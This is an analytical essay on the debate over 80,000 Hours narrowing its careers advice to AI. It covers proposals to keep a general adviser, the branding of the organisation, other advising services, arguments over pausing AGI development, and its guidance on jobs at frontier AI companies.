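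Even a clear fall in newcomers would be hard to attribute to 80,000 Hours alone. BiologyTranslated listed several other organisations that had recently narrowed their focus or cut their support for student outreach, including the course provider BlueDot, which had moved from biosecurity towards AI. Comparing people who came through 80,000 Hours with people who came through friends or local groups would help separate the effect of 80,000 Hours from that of the other organisations.

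## Proposals to keep a general careers adviser

Many people who regretted the refocus had no objection to 80,000 Hours doing more on AI. What they minded was losing the general adviser, and several of them suggested ways to have both. The thread under Bowerman's announcement contains four main options:

- A new organisation takes on AI careers, and 80,000 Hours stays general.
- 80,000 Hours moves most of its effort to AI under a new name and keeps a lean general service under the old one.
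- One organisation runs two websites, one about AI and one about careers in general.
- 80,000 Hours keeps its website and its name, and changes only what its staff work on.

Rockwell wanted a spin-out or sister organisation to handle the AI work while 80,000 Hours kept running at least a lean version of its old service. Rockwell did not think it was enough to keep the old articles online. The organisation had spent thirteen years earning trust and a high position in search results, and Rockwell thought smaller projects could not match that in the short term. Harnes also worried that visitors to a single site would be confused to find older pages that present several causes next to new ones centred on AI.

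Rebecca Herbst suggested the reverse, spinning out the work on other causes, and asked 80,000 Hours to remain open to this in case another group wanted to take it on. Cody Fenwick replied that staff had considered the idea but decided against it for the time being. The organisation had been moving in this direction for many years, he said, so no part of it had a separate focus that could be split off. This is a good reason not to divide the staff, since the same advisers and podcast hosts covered several causes. It is a weaker reason not to hand over the articles, because another group could have taken on the profiles of global health and climate change and kept them current.

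### Why staff preferred one site

Koehler told Harnes that the team was still deciding between a second website and a more AI-centred version of the existing one, and leaned weakly towards the latter. Koehler's tentative name for a second site was "10,000 Hours". That is five years of work, about the time then left until 2030. The organisation was not considering an entirely new body, which would take a lot of work when staff thought the change was urgent.

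A second site would also need an audience. The commenter Simon Newstead pointed out that the existing site had all the traffic and search reputation, and that a new brand could take years to build. If AGI might arrive in five years, that delay would use up much of the time available.

Koehler's main reason was that a cause-impartial organisation owes it to its readers to prioritise the problems it thinks most pressing and to explain why. Fenwick's honesty argument also applied to the existing site, whether or not there was a second one.

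This is a strong argument against one organisation running two websites, since the same people would run a general site that understated their views. It is weaker against a separate organisation, whose staff could sincerely believe that people should work on a range of causes. However, those staff would be hard to find. The commenter calebp, who supported the refocus, thought it much better than having most of the senior people leave for a new project while others ran 80,000 Hours under the same name. In that case, a general adviser might have kept the brand but lost many of the people who had earned its reputation.

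80,000 Hours has since launched a YouTube channel under a separate name, AI in Context, which partly tests the claim about audiences. The new AI brand quickly found a large audience and soon overtook the organisation's older channel. A careers website would probably have grown more slowly, because it relies more on search engines and links from other sites.

Nobody in the thread estimated the resources Rockwell's lean service would need. One adviser holding about 400 calls a year and one writer, together about 5% of the staff, could have kept a modest general service going. But in 80,000 Hours' view, even those two would do more good working on AI.

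### Two matching arguments

Another commenter, Jakob Lohmar, gave a short, two-premise argument for a general adviser. Jason replied with an argument of the same form for an adviser focused on AI.

| | Lohmar | Jason |
|---|---|---|
| What effective altruism needs | At least one organisation that gives careers advice across causes | At least one organisation that gives careers advice on AI risk, working at a high level now |
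| Who should provide it | 80,000 Hours, because of its experience, reputation and existing materials | 80,000 Hours, because no other organisation could do it as quickly |
| Conclusion | 80,000 Hours should advise across causes | 80,000 Hours should focus on AI |

A reader can accept every premise in the table. The conclusions conflict only because one organisation can't do both jobs fully. Jason therefore offered his argument as a way to find the real disagreement. The questions are which of the two gaps would do more harm if it had to stay open for the next one to three years, and which one another organisation could fill more easily.

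An example with invented numbers shows why both questions matter. Suppose the world loses 2 units of good for each year without a good AI adviser, and 1 unit for each year without a good general adviser. If other people could build an AI adviser in one year but would need three years to build a general one, 80,000 Hours should stay general, because staying would lose 2 units (2 × 1) and moving to AI would lose 3 (1 × 3). If other people needed two years to build an AI adviser, staying general would lose 4 units and the refocus would be right. So someone can think AI advice is twice as important as general advice and still want 80,000 Hours to leave it to others.

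Lohmar accepted that choosing one role meant giving up the other, but thought the organisation's history and brand suited it better to the general one. Jason's argument was based more on the organisation's staff, who already knew the field of AI risk and could advise a fairly large number of people. Both points are plausible. The name and search rankings were probably most useful to a general service, and the staff's knowledge to an AI service. The aim of a spin-out would have been to put each where it was most useful, but the separation would have been slow and disruptive.

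After Larks argued that 80,000 Hours was still cause-neutral, Lohmar said the decision looked best as the result of a neutral comparison that happened to favour AI. Lohmar wished the headline had announced a change of belief about the most valuable careers instead of a change of strategy. That would have made the reasoning clearer, but it would have left open who should advise people on the other causes.

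### Whether the name should change

Romain Barbe, the translator who had found effective altruism through the general site, was willing to accept the new priorities but not AI branding. He gave to AI himself and had co-founded Mieux Donner, a French organisation that encourages effective giving, which he expected to raise money for several jobs in AI. By his account, a general website had led to money and work for AI that an AI website would not have.

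Barbe also asked how many people had stayed out of AI work because the homepage mentioned other causes. He suspected that the broad branding did little to reduce work on AI, whereas with a narrow brand 80,000 Hours could lose partnerships, referrals and links from other websites. He put the possible loss at 13.5% of the people who come to effective altruism. That is close to the share of survey respondents who first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours, so he seems to have assumed that AI branding would turn all of them away, which overstates the loss.

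David Reinstein leaned instead towards a clearer change of brand, at least for some communications. If 80,000 Hours kept its general image, people might assume that it still covered careers in global health. A clearer change could show other organisations that there was room for them. The same reasoning applies to funders, who may be slow to pay for a general adviser if they think one already exists.

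Koehler told Barbe that 80,000 Hours planned to keep its branding around careers that do good, and described it as both "cause-neutral" and "cause-opinionated". The site would convey the new focus much more clearly, and staff would test different wordings on users. This could address much of Reinstein's concern without a new name, provided visitors interested in other causes learn where else to go. When a commenter called gergo asked whether the organisation would distance itself from effective altruism, as many others were doing to protect their reputations, Binksmith answered that it planned to keep its public association as before.

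### If AI progress stalls

Harnes also argued that putting the AI work in a spin-off with its own brand could protect the reputation of 80,000 Hours. If AI levelled off at a point that was impressive but plainly not transformative, an 80,000 Hours focused on AI might lose credibility for years, including credibility it had earned through its advice on other causes.

Siebe Rozendal thought this worry had quietly held back effective altruism's work on AI, and asked why people seldom considered the possible benefit. Rozendal argued that if 80,000 Hours was right, it would have identified the biggest cause ever. A separate brand would limit the gain as well as the loss, because most of the credit would go to the new brand.

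The gain may also be of limited use, because if full recognition comes only once AGI has arrived, little time may be left to use it to influence careers. A loss of trust after a plateau could affect decades of advice. This supports Harnes's position, unless steady progress earns the organisation credit well before AGI, which is possible. A spin-off would protect the old name only if the public saw the two organisations as separate, which would be hard to achieve if they shared staff and a history.

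Koehler and Messinger both accepted the risk. Koehler planned to reduce it by being open about the uncertainty and warning readers that a career plan that depends on fast progress may fail. Messinger expected that staff would have to admit embarrassment if AI plateaued, but did not want them to hide their beliefs to protect their reputation. By autumn 2026 AI had advanced faster than the trend Todd used in March 2025, so the organisation had not yet faced the outcome Harnes described.

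### What happened to the general service

80,000 Hours kept its website and name but changed its priorities. Bowerman expected the front page to keep introducing newcomers to the site through the general idea of careers that do good. Fenwick had left open the possibility of a separate website later, but the organisation put its new written material about AI on the existing one. It built a distinct AI brand only for video.

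Participants in the thread named Probably Good as the natural replacement more often than any other group. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism called Probably Good a natural home for much of this work. Chris Leong, who works on AI safety, had been reluctant to recommend its website but now found it much improved.

Probably Good was already expanding before the refocus, though the refocus may have sent it more applicants. Its job advert of 11 January 2025, *Groups / Advising Lead*, sought someone to advise people one to one and run workshops with university groups. Robinson wrote on 25 March that the organisation had just announced the return of its advising. Probably Good's *Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service* invited people at every career stage who were interested in a range of causes. *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (Probably Good, November 2025) reported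 that the organisation had roughly doubled its capacity since the relaunch and was developing its workshops for groups.

Hautala and JDBauman (2025), in *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping*, published estimates of how many people each service advises in a year. They drew on a list that advisers had compiled at a conference in London, and cautioned that it was not exhaustive. These are the largest services on it:

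| Service | Whom it mainly advises | People a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | People interested in AI risk, and some interested in its other top problems | 1,400–1,600 |
| Probably Good | Early and mid-career people, any cause | About 500 |
| Consultants for Impact | Current and former business consultants | 350–400 |
| Successif | Experienced people moving into AI safety | 300–400 |
| Magnify Mentoring | People from under-represented groups | About 300 |
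| Animal Advocacy Careers | People who want to help farmed animals | 275–300 |

Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers together advised about half as many people as 80,000 Hours. Hautala and JDBauman marked Probably Good's figure as uncertain and rising. If the figure does not include the doubling of capacity, Probably Good may now advise about 1,000 people a year.

Excluding 80,000 Hours and Successif, the smaller services together served an estimated total of roughly 2,500 people a year. That total combined single calls with six-month mentorships, and many of the services were only for people in one country, profession or religion. A business consultant or a student in Norway therefore had fairly good options, but someone outside these groups relied mainly on Probably Good.

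Successif was already advising 300 to 400 people, giving each several sessions, which is some evidence against Jason's premise that only 80,000 Hours could quickly supply advice on AI. But Successif only takes people with at least five years' experience, so it could not have replaced 80,000 Hours for students and recent graduates.

Advising calls are easier to replace than 80,000 Hours' website. People who have never heard of effective altruism will not apply for a call, so adding advisers would not reach them. In *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, BiologyTranslated mentioned Probably Good but could think of no current substitute for 80,000 Hours as an introduction to the different causes. BiologyTranslated had started reading about those causes after seeing the long list of problem profiles on a first visit to the site. The estimates of people advised do not show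 whether any other general site was close to matching the reach of 80,000 Hours.

New organisations had not filled every gap by September 2025 either. 80,000 Hours had suggested a specialist careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security, but none of the 17 organisations that Hautala and JDBauman profile is one. High Impact Medicine covers both biosecurity and global health, and served an estimated 80 doctors and medical students that year. Effective Environmentalism is the specialist in climate careers. It mainly offers written guides and a community, and had no clear figure for the number of people it advised.

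## Reactions from people who already put AI first

Several people who work on AI safety or rank it near the top of their priorities welcomed the refocus in the comments on Bowerman's announcement. Agustín Covarrubias had worried that effective altruism organisations, especially the bigger ones, would react too slowly as the risks from AI became more urgent. Covarrubias expected the change to require a lot of restructuring, but thought it would suit the strengths of 80,000 Hours. Chris Leong, who considers short AI timelines very possible, was "extremely glad".

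### Why they welcomed it

Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the staff, wanted the movement's institutions to act on their own view of the world, while making allowance for rules of thumb and outside opinion. Messinger had worried that parts of the community jumped too fast into whatever was new, and was reassured that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the subject for more than a year. That delay also partly supports Covarrubias's worry about slowness, since a year is a fifth of the time available if AGI is five years away.

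Larks likewise thought the decision applied cause neutrality well. Cause neutrality is a good reason for staff to stop running a programme they no longer think is best, but it doesn't show that their beliefs about AI are right. Messinger accepted that the decision could still be a mistake if it drove away part of the audience, if staff had misjudged the size of AI risk or of other problems, or if it damaged the community that later work depends on.

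The commenter calebp gave a more practical reason. Staff had increasingly wanted to concentrate on AI, and calebp thought outsiders underestimate how hard it is to run an organisation whose employees don't find its mission coherent. An official focus might also make it easier to hire people who know a lot about AI. The staff grew to 50 by early 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many of them would have applied without the new focus.

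The university organiser akash, who thinks AI might advance quickly, saw better public understanding as the benefit of the decision. Akash thought that most of the mainstream media, apart from Ezra Klein and one other New York Times journalist, were not taking AI progress seriously, and that 80,000 Hours could help correct this. The millions of views of its first AI in Context film suggest that it can reach a general audience, but convincing that audience may be harder. A commenter called JWS warned that interviews with people from the AI safety community would probably fail to persuade anyone who didn't already find that community credible. Like some later critics of the 80,000 Hours podcast, JWS wanted the show to invite sceptics, and suggested Melanie Mitchell and Timothy B. Lee.

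### Supporters who expected division

akash was less happy about what the decision would do to effective altruism. People working on other causes were already dissatisfied with how much attention, talent and money went to AI safety, and akash expected the refocus to make this worse. In akash's view, such tensions arise because 80,000 Hours is a core part of the movement and also an independent organisation with its own goals.

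Ben Plaut, the AI safety researcher who questioned how much say the staff should have, praised them for acting on their convictions, announcing the change openly and answering criticism. He thought the view that AGI is by far the most important issue was defensible, though he did not share it. But the announcement gave him the impression that 80,000 Hours thought it had settled how to do the most good, and he valued effective altruism for treating that as an open question.

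Plaut asked whether the organisation mainly wanted to help people do the most good by their own definition or by its definition. If its views are correct, the second approach will do more good in each case. But it may also weaken a community in which people with different views correct one another, a drawback Plaut thought was easy to overlook. He still found it entirely plausible that AGI was pressing enough to make the refocus worthwhile.

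### Whether to aim for a pause

Geoffrey Miller agreed that 80,000 Hours should emphasise AI more, but called its stated aim of helping the transition to AGI go well "catastrophically naive". Miller argued that the aim assumes three things: that researchers can solve alignment, that governments can agree on global safety treaties and enforce them in time, and that today's children can flourish in a world with AGI. Miller had seen no principled argument for any of them. If there is no safe way to build AGI, at least for the next few centuries, Miller argued, then talk of a good transition gives false comfort to developers, politicians and the public, and 80,000 Hours should be calling for AGI development to stop.

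Koehler counted research on how to achieve a pause as part of the new focus, but disagreed with Miller's outlook. Koehler thought that solving alignment was far from certain but not that unlikely, and that the world could manage without global treaties, though it would probably need other kinds of governance. Koehler was also more pessimistic than Miller about persuading everyone to give up such a commercially exciting technology.

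Greg Colbourn made a similar case when he asked Bowerman whether staff had seriously considered that a safe transition might be impossible. Colbourn wanted a significant share of resources to go towards slowing or stopping AGI, for example by campaigning for a well-enforced non-proliferation treaty. Bowerman agreed that more time would be very useful, but he doubted that a really effective pause was achievable and was more excited about other strategies. He also guessed that he thought catastrophe was less likely than Colbourn did.

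Colbourn answered that a safe transition was even harder to achieve than a pause. By Colbourn's account, most people in effective altruism put the chance of catastrophe between 1% and 20%, and assume without enough justification that things will turn out fine by default. They expect researchers to align AI well enough to keep people alive, but don't consider where imperfect alignment would eventually lead as people gradually lose control. Colbourn asked for an argument that a safe transition was achievable. Koehler and Bowerman had stated their estimates but not their reasoning, and Bowerman had said he lacked the capacity to discuss the pros and cons of a pause at that point.

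An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on those estimates. Suppose that a campaign raises the chance of an effective pause by one percentage point:

| | Risk of catastrophe without a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk removed by the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 90% | 10% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Optimist | 10% | 2% | 0.08 percentage points |

The campaign is worth ten times as much to the pessimist, even though both agree on what it can achieve. If the optimist also thinks it would raise the chance of a pause by only a tenth of a percentage point, the difference becomes a hundredfold. The optimist may then reasonably prefer safety research, which the pessimist expects to fail.

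A shorter timeline does not by itself show which of them is right, as the commenter Maxtandy pointed out when discussing the 2022 forecasting tournament with Cody Fenwick. Fenwick had noted that its participants already expected fast progress, with subject experts predicting advanced AI by 2046 and the best general forecasters by 2060. Maxtandy argued that if they still thought extinction unlikely, even faster progress should raise their estimate of the risk, but not by much. This argument is weaker if the extra speed leaves too little time for safety work.

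### Later statements on slowing down

By 2026, 80,000 Hours was discussing a slowdown more openly. In May, Qureshi's interview with Todd listed three ways to help without changing careers: donating, spreading ideas and building political will. Companies were unlikely to stop voluntarily, so broad political support would be needed for a "strategic pause" before AI systems that improve their own algorithms set off an unchecked feedback loop.

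This goes further than Koehler's March 2025 comment, which supported studying a pause but not campaigning for a worldwide halt. It is still far from Miller's position, because Todd's pause would come at a particular stage of development and the interview summary recommends building support for it only "if we want" one. 80,000 Hours takes no position on pausing in its strategy page from the same month.

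The podcast returned to the subject in an episode recorded on 29 June, when Reed (2026) asked the founder of Resolution, a new research non-profit, whether governments should slow AI development while researchers work out which safety methods they can trust. The guest thought that the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. 80,000 Hours published this view more than a year after Colbourn asked for such an argument. The guest's view makes it harder to dismiss a pause on the grounds that a safe transition is more achievable, though it doesn't establish that the companies' plans will fail.

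### Jobs at AI companies

Miller also accused 80,000 Hours of doing a lot of harm by encouraging young people in effective altruism to join AI companies to improve their safety culture. Miller wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had all talked about the risks and hired people from the movement, then carried on racing towards AGI. In Miller's view, the new employees made the companies look responsible while work on more powerful models advanced much faster than work on safety. Miller conceded that the plan might have offered some hope ten years earlier. Koehler's reply did not address this accusation.

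80,000 Hours had become more cautious about jobs at frontier AI companies before Miller wrote. It substantially revised its main advice on the subject, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), in August 2024. In a forum post with the same title, Koehler (2024) explained that events since the first version had made staff more concerned about these jobs, though they still thought some people should take them.

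In the earlier version, 80,000 Hours wrote that "many roles" had high potential to reduce risks, and listed the possibility of shaping a company's approach to governance as an advantage. In the revision, it changed "many" to "some" and removed that advantage from its summary. It now tells readers that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to work there. The organisation had therefore already moved some way towards Miller's view of the strategy that Miller attacked.

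In the revised article, 80,000 Hours sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It thinks the "overwhelming majority" of jobs at these companies, including many in marketing and other business roles, probably speed up the development of dangerous systems. It suggests looking instead at technical safety research, some governance work, designing policies for releasing models safely, and information security, such as protecting a model from theft. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly accelerates progress towards transformative AI.

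Safety research is hard to separate from research that speeds up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, helped developers control their models but also made the models more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance, but says people disagree strongly about which research does.

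Acceleration can also have benefits. If companies slow down now while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, progress could be faster when they resume, leaving less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. If a responsible company exists, it might also keep less careful rivals from setting the pace by staying ahead. Both arguments are speculative, and they count against an early pause and for some jobs at AI companies.

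80,000 Hours rejects the common excuse that if you don't take a harmful job, somebody else will. The excuse applies the idea of replaceability to harm. But a company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best. If the work is harmful, a better employee does more harm, and hiring from a larger pool of talent lets the company get more done.

The article also warns that colleagues may lead a new employee to take the risks less seriously, and that high pay makes it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Todd has discussed the arguments on both sides more recently. He stressed that people considering such jobs should keep questioning their own motives, according to *Your Biggest Lever*, The Cognitive Revolution's summary of a podcast interview from May 2026.

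Neither side has strong evidence about the overall effect. 80,000 Hours says Anthropic's 2023 policy, which set safety requirements for more powerful models, influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies. This suggests that one company can change its rivals' procedures, but it doesn't show that the procedures made AI safer or that employees from effective altruism were responsible. Miller could cite the speed of the race, but he couldn't show how the companies would have behaved without those employees. 80,000 Hours could learn more by tracking how many of the people it has helped into these companies stay in safety work, move to building more capable models or resign.

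The advice hardly changed with the refocus. In the March 2025 announcement, Bowerman named working at an AI company as an example of a role in which people can accidentally do a lot of harm. In September 2026, the article's last substantial update was still dated August 2024. It listed the leading companies as of summer 2024 and suggested that they might succeed in building highly powerful AI "in the next few decades". The job board still listed roles at these companies, so updating the article would have been an obvious use of the writing time that 80,000 Hours had moved to AI.

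### What "going well" should include

Maxtandy objected that people might use controllable AI to farm animals on a vast scale. The objection challenges anyone who puts AI first, because it concerns what they should be trying to achieve. A technical solution such as meat grown from cells might not prevent this, because some people might still prefer meat from animals. Maxtandy compared this to art, where some people prefer work by a human even if a machine can make something equivalent. If AI then made today's values permanent, later generations might be unable to correct them.

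Fenwick answered that "go well" covers the danger of locking in harmful values, and accepted that people might not be doing enough about it. Maxtandy doubted that careers advice could help, expecting most actions in a world transformed by AGI to have chaotic effects. Maxtandy also expected advisers to miss the most important facts, and readers to use the advice to justify choices they had really made for convenience, money or reputation. Fenwick replied that people who understand the main problems will do better on average than people who don't, even if some of them make things worse.

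Maxtandy made an exception for a few goals, such as preventing one person from controlling AI. This goal is close to preventing extreme power concentration, which 80,000 Hours ranks second among the world's problems. The organization's profile of gradual disempowerment also covers some ways people could lose the ability to change course. But ordinary voters and shoppers could bring about Maxtandy's scenario without a coup or a loss of control, by continuing to want cheap meat.

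Animals appear on the list mainly through factory farming, which ranks below the AI risks. In the interview with Qureshi, Todd said his book briefly discusses emerging challenges, including AI sentience and the legal questions it raises. A footnote on 80,000 Hours' strategy page includes animals and possible digital beings among those whose welfare counts.

A future could avoid all three of the risks the organisation focuses on and still contain enormous suffering among animals or digital minds. The strategy page does not explain how staff would compare such a future with one where humanity loses control. CB, the commenter who asked about animals, noted that some people in AI safety consider only humans, while others assume that an aligned AI will treat animals well by default. CB also pointed out that factory farms were already using AI to become more efficient.

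The listener who had praised the podcast's episode on insects suggested acting on this concern through episodes on subjects outside AI. Even if AI transforms society quickly, the listener argued, such episodes could make it more likely that whoever holds power cares about all beings that can suffer.
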